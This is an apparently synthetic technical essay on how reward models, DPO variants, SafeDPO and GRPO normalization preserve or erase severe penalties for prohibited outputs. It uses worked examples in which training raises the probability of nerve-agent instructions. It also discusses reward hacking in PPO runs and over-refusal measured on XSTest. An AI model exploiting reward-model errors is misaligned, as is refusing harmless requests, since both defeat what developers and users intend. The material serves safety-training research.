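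In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) estimate preference strength from signals that annotators already give off, such as how fast they decide. Because some people are slower than others, they compare response times only within similar groups, for example among one annotator's decisions. With simulated response times, the method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. Response time is a biased signal for prohibitions, because an annotator who needs two minutes to find a dangerous error would seem to have only a weak preference.

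### Chains of comparisons

Comparisons with intermediate answers can establish larger reward gaps than a direct comparison can show. Suppose 95% of judges prefer a refusal to incomplete nerve-agent instructions, and 95% prefer the incomplete instructions to complete ones. Each step adds a gap of log(19) = 2.9 points, so the model scores the complete instructions 5.9 points below the refusal. Ten such steps would span 29 points, a gap so large that practically no judge would prefer the lower-scoring answer in a direct comparison.

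A chain of comparisons adds up the steps that judges can perceive, and trivial qualities can have many such steps. If 90% of judges prefer each of ten successive revisions of a rough draft to the version before it, the reward model places the last revision 22 points above the draft. If judges compare a refusal directly with nerve-agent instructions and prefer the refusal 99.9% of the time, that gap is only 6.9 points, less than a third of the gap between the draft and its last revision.

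Chains of comparisons can also contradict each other. Xing shows that Bradley–Terry scores fit a set of comparisons exactly only if the log-odds around every closed loop sum to zero. Human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, violate this condition by more than sampling noise would explain. In one of Xing's constructed examples, about 60% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, because they attend more closely to the last pair. The best-fitting scores rank B above A, although A is the better answer and wins both of its comparisons.

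Most datasets contain few chains of comparisons. Khorasani and colleagues counted 6,765 prompts in their HelpSteer2 training data, and all but one had a single pair of responses. In HelpSteer3, 644 of 22,756 prompts had more than one pair. According to Lambert, annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT project ranked four to nine completions per prompt, which yields up to 36 pairs. But all the pairs from one annotator's ranking agree with each other, so they don't show how often one response is preferred to another, and saturation and early stopping again determine how wide the reward gaps become.

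### Severity margins

The most direct way to put size back into pairwise training is to ask annotators for it. Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin m from the score difference:

loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

In Lambert's example, an annotator rates the winner 5 and the loser 2, so m = 3. The gradient weight becomes 1 − σ(Δ − m). At Δ = 5 it is 0.12, compared with 0.0067 without a margin, so training keeps widening the gap for much longer. With m = 1,000, the weight would stay close to 1 until the gap approached 1,000. The reward model can therefore learn P from a margin.

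Annotators' scales are too short to show how much worse a violation is than an ordinary bad answer. On a scale from 1 to 3, nerve-agent instructions that lose to a refusal get a 3, and so may an empty reply that loses to a full answer. To separate these cases, developers would have to give pairs with a violation their own margin, far above the annotators' range, and those pairs would then dominate the reward model's training. When both responses are violations, training would still raise the reward of the less bad one, and a larger margin between them would raise it further.

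The evidence for ordinary margins is modest. Lambert reports that Llama 3's developers dropped the margin term because they saw diminishing improvements at larger scale. Khorasani and colleagues also prove that knowing the margins is not always enough to separate true gaps from judges' noise. With three answers, the two can be separated only if the margin between the first and third differs from the sum of the first-to-second and second-to-third margins. Otherwise, a different noise scale with adjusted scores fits equally well. Excluding comparisons of a response with itself, no prompt in their HelpSteer2 data and only 12 in HelpSteer3 met the general form of this condition.

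### A reference point for each prompt

Other fixes give the scores a zero point. The simplest is to subtract the average score of some reference responses to the same prompt, which cancels c(x). A score of zero then means "as good as the average reference response", so the zero point depends on which model wrote the references. If that model usually complies with a dangerous request, compliance scores about zero.

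Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that this kind of centering also discards useful information. It preserved every ranking within a prompt, but the responses with the highest centered scores were 0.07 to 0.33 points less helpful than those with the highest raw scores. They got better results by training models to also match each prompt's average human rating. These models selected responses rated about 0.1 points higher than those selected by models trained without the averages, although they ranked answers to the same prompt slightly less accurately. An average rating is an absolute judgement, which pairwise comparisons cannot provide, and a cost model with a meaningful zero also needs absolute labels.

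*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) uses a fixed answer as the reference. For harmlessness, it is a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". The difference r − r_ref is positive when the completion is better than refusing and negative when it is worse. Both sets of nerve-agent instructions from the earlier example should now score below zero, provided the reward model has learned from other comparisons that refusing is better than giving such instructions.

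Subtracting a reference score matters only if a later step treats scores above and below it differently. The subtraction shifts the scores of all completions of a prompt equally, so GRPO cancels it when it subtracts the group mean, and the optimum of the KL-regularized objective stays the same. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, centering alone left PPO's results unchanged.

### Transforming the scores

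Wang and colleagues' next step is to take the logarithm of the sigmoid of the centered score. This is the log of the probability that the completion beats the reference. Fu and colleagues, in work from 2025, use the sigmoid itself. The two functions treat violations very differently:

| Score minus reference | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| −10 | −10.00005 | 0.000045 |
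| −5 | −5.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| +5 | −0.0067 | 0.9933 |
| +10 | −0.000045 | 0.99995 |

The log-sigmoid transformation compresses reward differences only among answers that score well above the reference. Wang and colleagues consider two answers that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and a KL coefficient of 1, the optimal policy favors the second by an extra factor of 10, though people would barely notice the difference. With transformed scores, the factor is 1.01. Below the reference, the transformation changes almost nothing, so whatever severity the reward model has learned still reaches the optimizer. An answer that beats the reference 1% of the time keeps its tenfold advantage over one that does so 0.1% of the time.

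The logarithm also changes the effect of adding several rewards, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given completion, the product is the probability that the completion is good in both respects, so the sum behaves like a logical AND.

Suppose nerve-agent instructions beat the helpfulness reference 99.9% of the time and the harmlessness reference 1% of the time, while a refusal beats them 10% and 50% of the time. The raw scores sum to 6.9 − 4.6 = +2.3 for the instructions and −2.2 + 0 = −2.2 for the refusal, so at a KL coefficient of 1 the raw sum favors the instructions by a factor of about 90. The products of the win probabilities are 0.01 for the instructions and 0.05 for the refusal, which favor the refusal by a factor of 5. Helpfulness can still outweigh harm under the product. If the refusal had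 only a 0.1% chance of beating the helpfulness reference, its product would be 0.0005 and the instructions would be favored by a factor of 20.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Transformed rewards gave higher win rates than raw rewards at every distance from the starting model, for single rewards and for their sum. The log-sigmoid without the reference point did worse than raw rewards, as expected when c(x) is arbitrary. These tests measured win rates over the starting model, so they don't show how often severe violations remained. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) uses a similarly shaped function from economics, steep for low rewards and flat for high ones. Models trained with it scored as more helpful and less harmful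 than models trained on weighted averages of the rewards.

Modeling a true veto requires a different likelihood. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) fits several rewards, ranked by priority, to ordinary pairwise choices. The second reward affects the choice only when the two options differ on the first by less than a tolerance, which the method also estimates. Such a model could represent judges who never trade safety for helpfulness, if the comparisons include enough cases where the two conflict.

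The sigmoid keeps the reward between 0 and 1. A refusal as good as the reference response gets a reward of 0.5, so a violation can score at most half a point below that refusal. A poor answer that loses to the reference 99% of the time gets 0.01, almost the same as a violation. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy lowers the odds of a violation relative to that refusal by at most a factor of e⁵, or about 150. Developers can lower the odds further only by shrinking the KL coefficient for all outputs.

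Fu and colleagues designed the method to counter reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. In their PPO runs, hacking began once the reward passed a threshold, which was about 6 in one setup. The bounded reward stayed below that threshold, and the method's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was at least five percentage points higher than those of its competitors. One competitor, the log-sigmoid transformation, did not prevent hacking in this comparison, although Wang and colleagues had found that it reduced hacking.

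The case for bounding rewards from above is much stronger than the case for bounding them from below. Fu and colleagues found low rewards safer to optimize than high ones, and capping the reward from above also reduced hacking. Such a cap leaves every penalty at full size. They bound both sides because extreme rewards make returns more variable and PPO's value function harder to train. A reward of −1,000 would cause those problems even with a cap on high rewards.

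## What direct preference optimization leaves undetermined

PPO and GRPO use a reward model to score fresh samples, so they can penalize a violation that appears in none of the annotators' comparisons. DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset.

### From the optimum to the loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

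r(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z, but it is the same for all completions of a prompt, so β log Z cancels from the difference between two rewards, which is all that the Bradley–Terry model uses. Write r̂(y) for what remains, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), with π now the policy in training. For a winner w and a loser l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l)

The cancellation makes DPO practical, but it also removes any absolute level of reward, as in a pairwise reward model. The implicit reward r̂ is zero when an output is exactly as probable under the trained policy as under the reference policy, whether or not the output is acceptable.

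Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any reward function, some r̂ implies the same preferences and the same optimal policy. If comparisons linked every possible output for a prompt, they would determine the ratios between all the outputs' probabilities, and therefore the policy, because probabilities sum to 1. Real datasets usually compare only two outputs per prompt, so they leave most of these ratios undetermined.

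### Fading updates

Differentiating the loss gives the update:

change in parameters ∝ β σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) [∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l)]

The bracketed term raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, and the factor in front is the pair's weight. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so every r̂ is 0 and every pair has a weight of one half, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes. The weight then falls as the winner's r̂ rises relative to the loser's, as it does in a reward model. If training has multiplied the odds of the winner against the loser by k, the weight is 1/(1 + k^β).

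| Increase in the winner's odds, k | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 0.20 | 0.000001 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.01 | 10⁻²⁰ |

The danger of the loser appears nowhere in this formula, so two pairs get the same weight whenever their odds have shifted equally.

Even at β = 0.1, a small change in the probability of each token can greatly reduce the weight, because the odds are for whole texts. If each token of a 200-token rejected response becomes 1.26 times less likely, the whole response becomes 10²⁰ times less likely and the weight falls to 1%. The model may still be able to give the same instructions in other words.

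Rafailov and colleagues found that training without the fading weight can make the model's output degenerate. Developers who want to push harder against violations therefore have to weaken a safeguard against degenerate output.

Despite this fading, the loss may have no finite target. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that if one output always loses, DPO's optimum gives it zero probability for every β. In a small dataset this can happen by chance, because an output that would lose 80% of its comparisons may appear in only one and lose it. If a clumsy answer and a violation both lose every comparison, the exact minimum treats both as forbidden, which erases the difference in category between them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model is less affected because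 developers underfit it in practice, which keeps its reward gaps finite.

### A falling loss and a spreading violation

Suppose a user asks for nerve-agent instructions, and the dataset contains one pair for this prompt. The annotator preferred a brief refusal to a rambling one. The instructions themselves are not in the data. With β = 0.1, training might change the probabilities as follows:

| Output | Before | After | r̂ after training |
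|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal (preferred) | 0.01 | 0.001 | −0.23 |
| Rambling refusal (rejected) | 0.01 | 0.000001 | −0.92 |
| Nerve-agent instructions (unlisted) | 0.05 | 0.4 | +0.21 |
| Everything else | 0.93 | 0.599 | −0.04 |

The difference r̂_w − r̂_l has risen from 0 to 0.69, so the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.41. The policy has improved by DPO's measure, even though the preferred refusal is ten times rarer and the violation is eight times more common. The violation has the highest implicit reward in the table.

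A much better policy has the same loss. If the probability of the brief refusal rose to 0.5, that of the rambling one fell to 0.0005 and the instructions disappeared, the odds within the pair would again have shifted 1,000-fold and the loss would still be 0.41. *C2-DPO* (2025) explains that the loss imposes only one constraint on the pair's two unknown probabilities, so both can shrink toward zero together.

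A policy can minimize the DPO loss completely and still give the instructions almost every time. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that a policy minimizes the loss completely if it assigns zero probability to every listed loser and some probability, however little, to every listed winner.

DPO gives no direct signal about an output missing from its preference pairs, because that output's probability does not appear in the loss. GRPO samples from the current model, so it would sample and penalize a violation more often as the violation became more common. With groups of eight, the chance that a group contains the instructions would rise from 34% when the model gives them with probability 0.05 to 98% at 0.4. DPO has no such correction unless developers generate new pairs from the current model and have someone judge them.

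### How training can reach that point

The gradient gives the two log-probabilities equal and opposite weight, as Wang and colleagues show in their study of negative learning. The rejected output's log-probability nevertheless often moves further. In a toy policy with one adjustable score per output, an update raises the winner's score by a small amount d and lowers the loser's by d. Once the probabilities again sum to 1, the changes in log-probability are

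winner: +d(1 − π_w + π_l)

loser: −d(1 + π_w − π_l)

If the winner has a probability of 0.9 and the loser 0.01, the winner's log-probability rises by 0.11d and the loser's falls by 1.89d, 17 times as much. A log-probability cannot exceed zero but can fall without limit, so an output that is already likely has little room to rise. If both outputs are equally probable, the two changes are equal in size.

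The update to the model's scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities, stays bounded as the loser's probability approaches zero, though some analyses describe a larger imbalance. *3D-Properties* (2024) calculates that the loss is π_w/π_l times as sensitive to the loser's probability as to the winner's, which would be 1,000 times at the end of the example. *InfoPO* (2025) concludes that the gradient becomes extremely large as the loser's probability approaches zero. The ratio describes sensitivity to changes in probability, not in scores. In a softmax, the gradient of a probability shrinks in proportion to the probability itself, which cancels the loss's growing sensitivity.

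In the toy policy, an update always makes the winner more probable. The fall in the example requires a network in which outputs share parameters. Suppose training can adjust only two weights, one for how apologetic an output is and one for how direct it is:

| Output | Apology | Directness | Change in log-score after both weights move by 1 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal (preferred) | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0.001 |
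| Rambling refusal (rejected) | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0.0001 |
| Nerve-agent instructions | 0 | 2 | +2 | 0.28 |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

The update follows the difference between the two refusals' features, a rule that *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* derives for models of this kind. The brief refusal is less apologetic and more direct, so training lowers the apology weight and raises the directness weight by the same amount. Since the brief refusal is still quite apologetic, the lower apology weight hurts it more than the higher directness weight helps. The instructions benefit most because they are direct and unapologetic. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60. If training on this pair continues, the loss approaches zero and the probability of the instructions approaches 1.

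In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion for a simplified language model. The preferred response's probability tends to fall more when the network's internal representations of the two responses are more alike. They call this drop "likelihood displacement" and also measured it in real models, where probability moved from refusals to harmful answers.

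*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes work on another account, the "squeezing effect", in which the probability DPO takes from rejected responses goes mostly to the outputs that were already most likely. Wang and colleagues caution against extending this from a single update to a whole training run. In their DPO experiments, pushing down rejected responses clearly steered the model toward its final answers only late in training, and only on prompts from a related dataset, not on prompts like those in training. The DPO loss therefore does not determine where the probability goes, which depends on the model, the prompt and the stage of training.

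### What the variants restore

We can also use the example to test proposed replacements for the loss. The table gives the loss before training and at two possible end points. In the first, the probability of the preferred refusal falls to 0.001, as above. In the second, it stays at 0.01 and the probability of the rejected refusal falls to 0.00001. The probability of the instructions rises to 0.4 in both.

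| Loss | Before | Preferred refusal falls | Preferred refusal holds | What it restores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.41 | – |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 25 | 3.6 | 3.6 | Neither size nor category |
| DPO with an offset of 1 | 1.31 | 0.86 | 0.86 | Size, within limits |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.41 | Neither size nor category |
| SafeDPO | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.41 | Category, for outputs in the data |

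Only DPO-Positive rates either end point as worse than the start, and it does so because of the refusal, not the violation.

### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replace DPO's loss with a squared distance from a fixed target. If h is the increase in the log-odds of the winner against the loser, identity preference optimization (IPO) minimizes

(h − 1/(2τ))²

where τ plays the role of β. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so training stops once the odds have risen about 150-fold. For two outputs that start out equally likely, one of which always wins, DPO's optimum is 100% and 0% whatever the coefficient. IPO's is 99.3% and 0.7% at τ = 0.1, and 62% and 38% at τ = 1.

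This stops DPO from eliminating an answer merely because it lost its only comparison. It is worse for prohibitions, because a violation that loses every comparison still keeps some probability by design. The target is also the same for every pair, regardless of the size of the penalty or the category.

IPO doesn't determine the probability of an output missing from the comparisons either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO keeps the ratio of the two compared outputs' probabilities near the reference ratio, but doesn't keep either probability near its own reference value. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum if the comparisons cover every output the policy can produce. They also give an example with infinitely many optima, in which one of three outputs is absent from the data.

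### Offsets for severity

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) accounts for severity by including an offset Δ in the DPO loss, with a larger Δ when the losing response is much worse. The loss becomes −log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l − Δ), the same form as Llama 2's margin loss for reward models, and the gradient weight on each pair becomes σ(r̂_l − r̂_w + Δ).

The weight cannot exceed 1 and starts at 0.5 for a pair without an offset, so even an enormous offset only doubles the first update. Offsets of 10 and 1,000 give practically the same starting weight but differ in how long it stays near 1. At β = 0.1, meeting an offset of 10 on a 200-token violation requires each token to become about 1.6 times less likely, if the winner's probability stays the same. Training can achieve that, but an offset of 1,000 requires a factor of e⁵⁰ per token, which is out of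 reach. All very large offsets therefore act alike.

Amini and colleagues mostly set the offset Δ to the logarithm of the difference between two scores, which shrinks the hundredfold ratio between penalties of 1,000 and 10 to threefold. Their sentiment experiments used rewards between 0 and 2, so no offset exceeded 0.69, and pairs with the same sentiment had negative offsets. The method therefore worked partly by lowering the margin required for unimportant pairs. Setting Δ to the raw difference produced a similar reward but moved the model further from the reference policy, with a KL divergence of about 1 instead of 0.4.

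The toxicity experiment more closely resembles training a model to follow a prohibition. Amini and colleagues trained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. With datasets of 8,000 or 9,000 examples, DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while DPO with an offset cut it almost in half. With 10,000 examples, DPO without the offset came much closer to the offset version's result. Offsets seem to help DPO learn more from limited data, but these results don't show that training preserves the magnitude of a very large penalty.

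An offset restores the distinction between violations and ordinary faults only if the scores already separate them. It also does not prevent likelihood displacement, because the policy can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected outputs while lowering the probability of both.

### Anchoring the preferred output

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes added regularization as the existing remedy for likelihood displacement. DPO-Positive, one of several such losses that Razin and colleagues list, subtracts a term whenever the winner becomes less probable than it was under the reference policy:

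loss = −log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l − λ · max(0, −r̂_w))

In the example, any λ above 3 makes the first end point worse than no training. But the extra term is zero once the preferred refusal returns to a probability of 0.01, so the probability of the instructions can still rise to 0.4 while that of other unlisted outputs falls.

Other variants add an ordinary imitation loss on the winner, which keeps raising its probability past the reference level. This leaves less probability for other responses, but the reduction is slow when the winner is long. A 50-token refusal has a total probability of just 0.5% even when each token has a probability of 0.9. Razin and colleagues found that adding an imitation loss was less effective against harmful displacement than removing pairs whose two responses are very similar.

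*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) protects the preferred response by weakening the push against a rejected response that is already improbable. This suits a pair in which both responses are refusals. But if the rejected response is a violation, a developer who wants it never to occur would want that push to continue.

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) addresses the cause more directly. It attributes the missing constraint to an oversimplified regularizer and restores the complete one, which covers all responses. Unlisted responses then share one fixed probability ratio, which serves as a baseline for the labeled ones. The instructions could no longer rise eightfold while other unlisted responses fell. But they would keep their share of the unlisted responses' total probability, because nothing in the data marks them as forbidden. The complete regularizer requires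 too much computation, so the method approximates it.

All of these losses limit displacement, and none of them contains P or a label for violations.

### SafeDPO's hard constraint

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts by giving every unsafe output a reward of minus infinity, which excludes it from the KL-regularized optimum in the same way that Korbak and colleagues excluded curse words.

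Their proof also shows how large a finite penalty would need to be. Let R be the range of ordinary rewards, s the smallest share of safe outputs under the reference policy for any prompt, and ε the tolerated probability of a violation. A penalty of

R + β log((1 − s)/s) + β log((1 − ε)/ε)

is enough. With R = 10, s = 1%, β = 0.1 and ε of one in a billion, that is about 12.5. At the exact optimum, then, developers don't need a penalty of 1,000, provided that 12.5 reaches the optimizer intact.

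In training, SafeDPO replaces the infinite penalty with a safe or unsafe label on each response. If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays unchanged. If only the preferred response is unsafe, the trainer swaps winner and loser. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair, so it never trains the model to favor the less complete of two sets of nerve-agent instructions. But such a prompt contributes nothing to training, like a GRPO group in which every completion is a violation. Losses that mark single outputs as bad, such as KTO, could still use those responses.

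After the swap, SafeDPO still uses the DPO loss, which gives the same update to an unsafe response and a clumsy but safe one if each loses one comparison to a safe response. SafeDPO therefore adds an offset Δ only to pairs of one safe and one unsafe response. Kim and colleagues prove that the offset doesn't change the optimum, because unsafe responses already have zero probability there. In finite training, the offset is the only term that penalizes an unsafe response more than an ordinary losing response.

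They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. A cost model then judged the share of harmless responses:

| Training method | Harmless, Δ = 0 | Harmless, Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness preferences | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| The same, without pairs whose winner is unsafe | 50.5% | 62.1% |
| DPO on harmlessness preferences | 76.8% | 93.9% |
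| SafeDPO | high, exact figure not given | 97.2% |

Deleting the misleading pairs helped far less than reversing them, because deletion also discards the evidence against the unsafe response. The offset added 12 to 17 points to ordinary DPO, so a severity term helps even when the policy learns only from pairs. With the offset, DPO trained on harmlessness preferences came within about three points of SafeDPO, though it scored lower on helpfulness.

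SafeDPO stayed safe with offsets from Δ = 0 to 20, but helpfulness deteriorated at Δ = 50. Kim and colleagues explain that the weight then stays near 1 and doesn't fade, as Rafailov and colleagues had found it needed to.

The labels also cover only the responses in the dataset. In the example, both refusals are safe, so SafeDPO leaves the pair unchanged and adds no offset, and its loss falls just as DPO's does while the instructions become more common. But a network can generalize from labeled violations to ones outside the dataset, and SafeDPO's results suggest that it does. On XSTest, a benchmark of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, all of its answers to the unsafe prompts were harmless. It also fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% to 4% for the other methods trained for safety.

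## Experiments that vary the penalty or the normalization

If standardization removes the size of a reward term, changing the term's coefficient should not affect the outcome, but removing the division by the standard deviation should. In July 2026, Wang tested both predictions in one series of training runs with the same tasks and reward signal.

The main runs used ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation in which an agent has up to 50 steps to finish a chore. The agent received 10 points for success and 0 for failure, and lost 0.1 for each invalid action. Wang added a bonus for foresight. At every step, the model predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The bonus was the change in this score since the previous step, multiplied by a coefficient λ. Rises and falls in the score cancel over an episode, so the total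 bonus could not exceed λ. At λ = 0.1, the maximum bonus was 1% of the reward for success.

### A tenfold change in the coefficient

Wang trained Qwen3-4B with three values of λ. Success rates are averages over the last six checks during training.

| λ | Largest advantages when every attempt in a group failed | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | – | 49.5% |
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0% |
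| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0% |

The advantages show no trend, and every run with the bonus collapsed. Without the division, the advantages would have been around ±0.1 at the largest λ. Early in training, all four attempts at a task often failed, so their rewards differed only in the bonus and the invalid-action penalty. Dividing by that small spread produced full-sized advantages, and the model learned to keep its surroundings predictable. It then succeeded less often, which produced more groups of failures and strengthened the effect.

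Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent alongside a healthy one. The collapsed agent visited fewer locations per episode (1.25, compared with 4.6) and repeated actions more often (a rate of 0.93, compared with 0.21). But it took fewer invalid actions, the only behavior the reward prohibited (0.5% of its actions, compared with 17.3%).

At λ = 0.01, the invalid-action penalty was ten times the bonus coefficient, so the ±7.3 may have come mostly from the penalty. Wang acknowledges that the sweep can't separate the two terms. The main reason to blame the bonus is that runs with the same penalty but no bonus trained normally.

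The two smaller values of λ had one run each. The collapse is better established, since it recurred in a second run at λ = 0.1, in models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and with group sizes of 8 and 16. Wang also committed to predictions before the runs finished, correctly expecting that λ would not matter but wrongly expecting the largest model to collapse last.

### Removing only the division

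Wang then kept λ at 0.1 but stopped dividing by the standard deviation, so the trainer only subtracted the group mean. Success recovered to 51.6%. A run with neither the division nor the bonus reached 52.6%, so the bonus had no measurable effect at its true size. In a larger test of 140 games, the agent trained with the division succeeded in 0.7% and the one trained without it in 52.9%. The same change in WebShop, a simulated online store, raised success from 1.0% to 59.4%, close to the 60.4% of a run with the division but no bonus.

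Other ways of computing the advantage help to locate the problem:

| Baseline and scale | With the bonus | Without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean, group standard deviation | 1.0% | 49.5% |
| Group mean only | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Average of the other attempts | 40.6% | 44.8% |
| Batch mean, batch standard deviation | 48.4% | 55.2% |
| PPO's value function | 37.5% | no matching run |

Only division by the group's own standard deviation caused a collapse. Batch standardization probably avoided one because successes elsewhere in the batch, worth 10 points each, kept the standard deviation large and the bonus small. The smaller differences in the table mean little, since most entries come from a single run. In the 4-billion-parameter baseline, the final success rate ranged from 39.1% to 51.6% when only the random seed changed.

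When Wang resumed a collapsed run without the division, the advantages shrank to about 0.1, but the agent still scored 0% at all 11 later checks. Wang also replaced the prediction score with random numbers of the same variance, and success fell to 23.4%, but the agent didn't collapse completely. Amplified noise therefore does damage by itself, but a full collapse seems to require a signal that the model can learn to raise.

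Wang's term was a small bonus for prediction, and these runs did not measure safety. But the cancellation also applies to a penalty, because the algebra is the same. The risk from minor terms, such as the formatting bonus in the earlier group of eight violations, applies too.

The sweep covered coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1, so it demonstrates how a tiny term can grow. It is weaker evidence about whether a penalty of 1,000 would shrink, which is a safety developer's concern. Wang also did not repeat the sweep without the division to test whether the coefficient regains its influence.

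### Rewards from a preference model

The division has a much milder effect in ordinary RLHF. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with eight answers per prompt scored by a Bradley–Terry reward model. It compared GRPO with and without the division for three rewards. One was the reward model's score alone. The other two multiplied that score by a measure of how much an answer differed from the other seven, either in four-word phrases or in meaning.

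| Reward | Division by standard deviation | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Arena-Hard creative writing win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × different phrases | Yes | 48.5% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| Quality × different phrases | No | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
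| Quality × different meaning | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Removing the division improved eight of the nine comparisons. Each setting had only one trained model, and the Arena-Hard figures are uncertain by about three to four points either way, so the consistency is more persuasive than any single gain. The gains were modest here and much larger in Wang's runs because the models were trained differently. Eight answers to an ordinary prompt usually differ in quality, so the division amplifies a mixture of real differences and noise. In Wang's groups of failures, every answer had failed the task, so the division had no difference in task success to amplify.

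The last pair of rows is the most relevant to penalties. Multiplying the reward by difference in meaning lowers it for near-duplicates, and this deduction changed the model's behavior more when the trainer did not rescale it. But the deduction was moderate, and the benchmarks measured quality and variety, so a prohibited answer would have affected the scores only if the judge happened to mark it down.

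### Earlier ablations of PPO

Researchers had questioned PPO's rescaling steps before RLHF became common. Zheng and colleagues describe two such studies. Engstrom and colleagues found that much of PPO's apparent superiority might come from small code changes rather than the algorithm. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared many design choices in a single implementation and found that normalizing advantages brought no significant improvement, but policy initialization mattered a great deal.

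Zheng and colleagues repeated some of these comparisons in 2023 on a Chinese language model with 7 billion parameters, using training prompts that included 8,000 about harmlessness and 20,000 about helpfulness. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation had little effect on the course of training, contrary to what Engstrom and colleagues had found. Judging from the algebra, this may be because their PPO also standardized advantages, which cancels most of any earlier change of scale.

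Zheng and colleagues then normalized rewards and clipped them at different limits. The runs looked alike at first, but those with looser limits later moved further from the original model and reached higher rewards. Higher rewards did not mean better answers, since in unrestrained PPO runs the model had learned to exploit the reward model with long, formulaic responses that people did not prefer. They therefore could not identify the best limit from the reward curves. They recommended a loose limit combined with a KL penalty, which kept training stable for longer than clipping did.

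The final recipe normalizes and clips every reward, yet the model trained with it still became more harmless. On held-out harmlessness prompts in English, human judges preferred its answers 62% of the time and those of the model before RLHF 5% of the time. Normalized rewards evidently preserve enough information for a model to learn which answers are better. A large penalty is meant to make the worst answers rarer than merely poor ones, and we can't tell from this comparison whether that happened.

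Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward whitening and found little difference in quality once they accounted for length. Both teams studied stability and average quality on rewards of ordinary size, without adding a rare, extreme penalty, where the choice of normalizer should matter most.

### Penalty weights in a control problem

In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) tested a much wider range of penalty weights, though not on a language model. They trained a controller for a simulated hybrid vehicle. Over 3,605 steps, the controller had to use little fuel and finish with the battery between 54.8% and 55.2% charged. If the final charge fell outside that range, the controller received a penalty at the last step, roughly proportional to the size of the miss. During training, they compared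 48 simultaneous drives and standardized the returns separately at each time step.

| Penalty weight | Share of drives that met the battery target |
|---|---|
| 100 | 39.8% |
| 300 | 75.0% |
| 350 | 79.7% |
| 1,000 | 49.2% |

The weight mattered despite standardization because running costs also varied between drives. Finishing one percentage point outside the permitted band lowered the return by about 1 point at a weight of 100 and about 10 at a weight of 1,000, while a good drive had a total return of about −234. At these weights the penalty is one of several sources of variation in return, and standardization preserves their relative sizes. The result therefore doesn't contradict Wang's, where almost all the variation came from one kind of signal.

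Rownak and colleagues attribute the decline at a penalty weight of 1,000 to large gradient variance introduced by the penalty. But they also prove that standardization normally gives the advantages a variance of 1 at each step, whatever the penalty weight. A few bad misses may instead have determined the scale and made near misses almost indistinguishable from hits, much as a huge penalty shrinks the differences between harmless answers.

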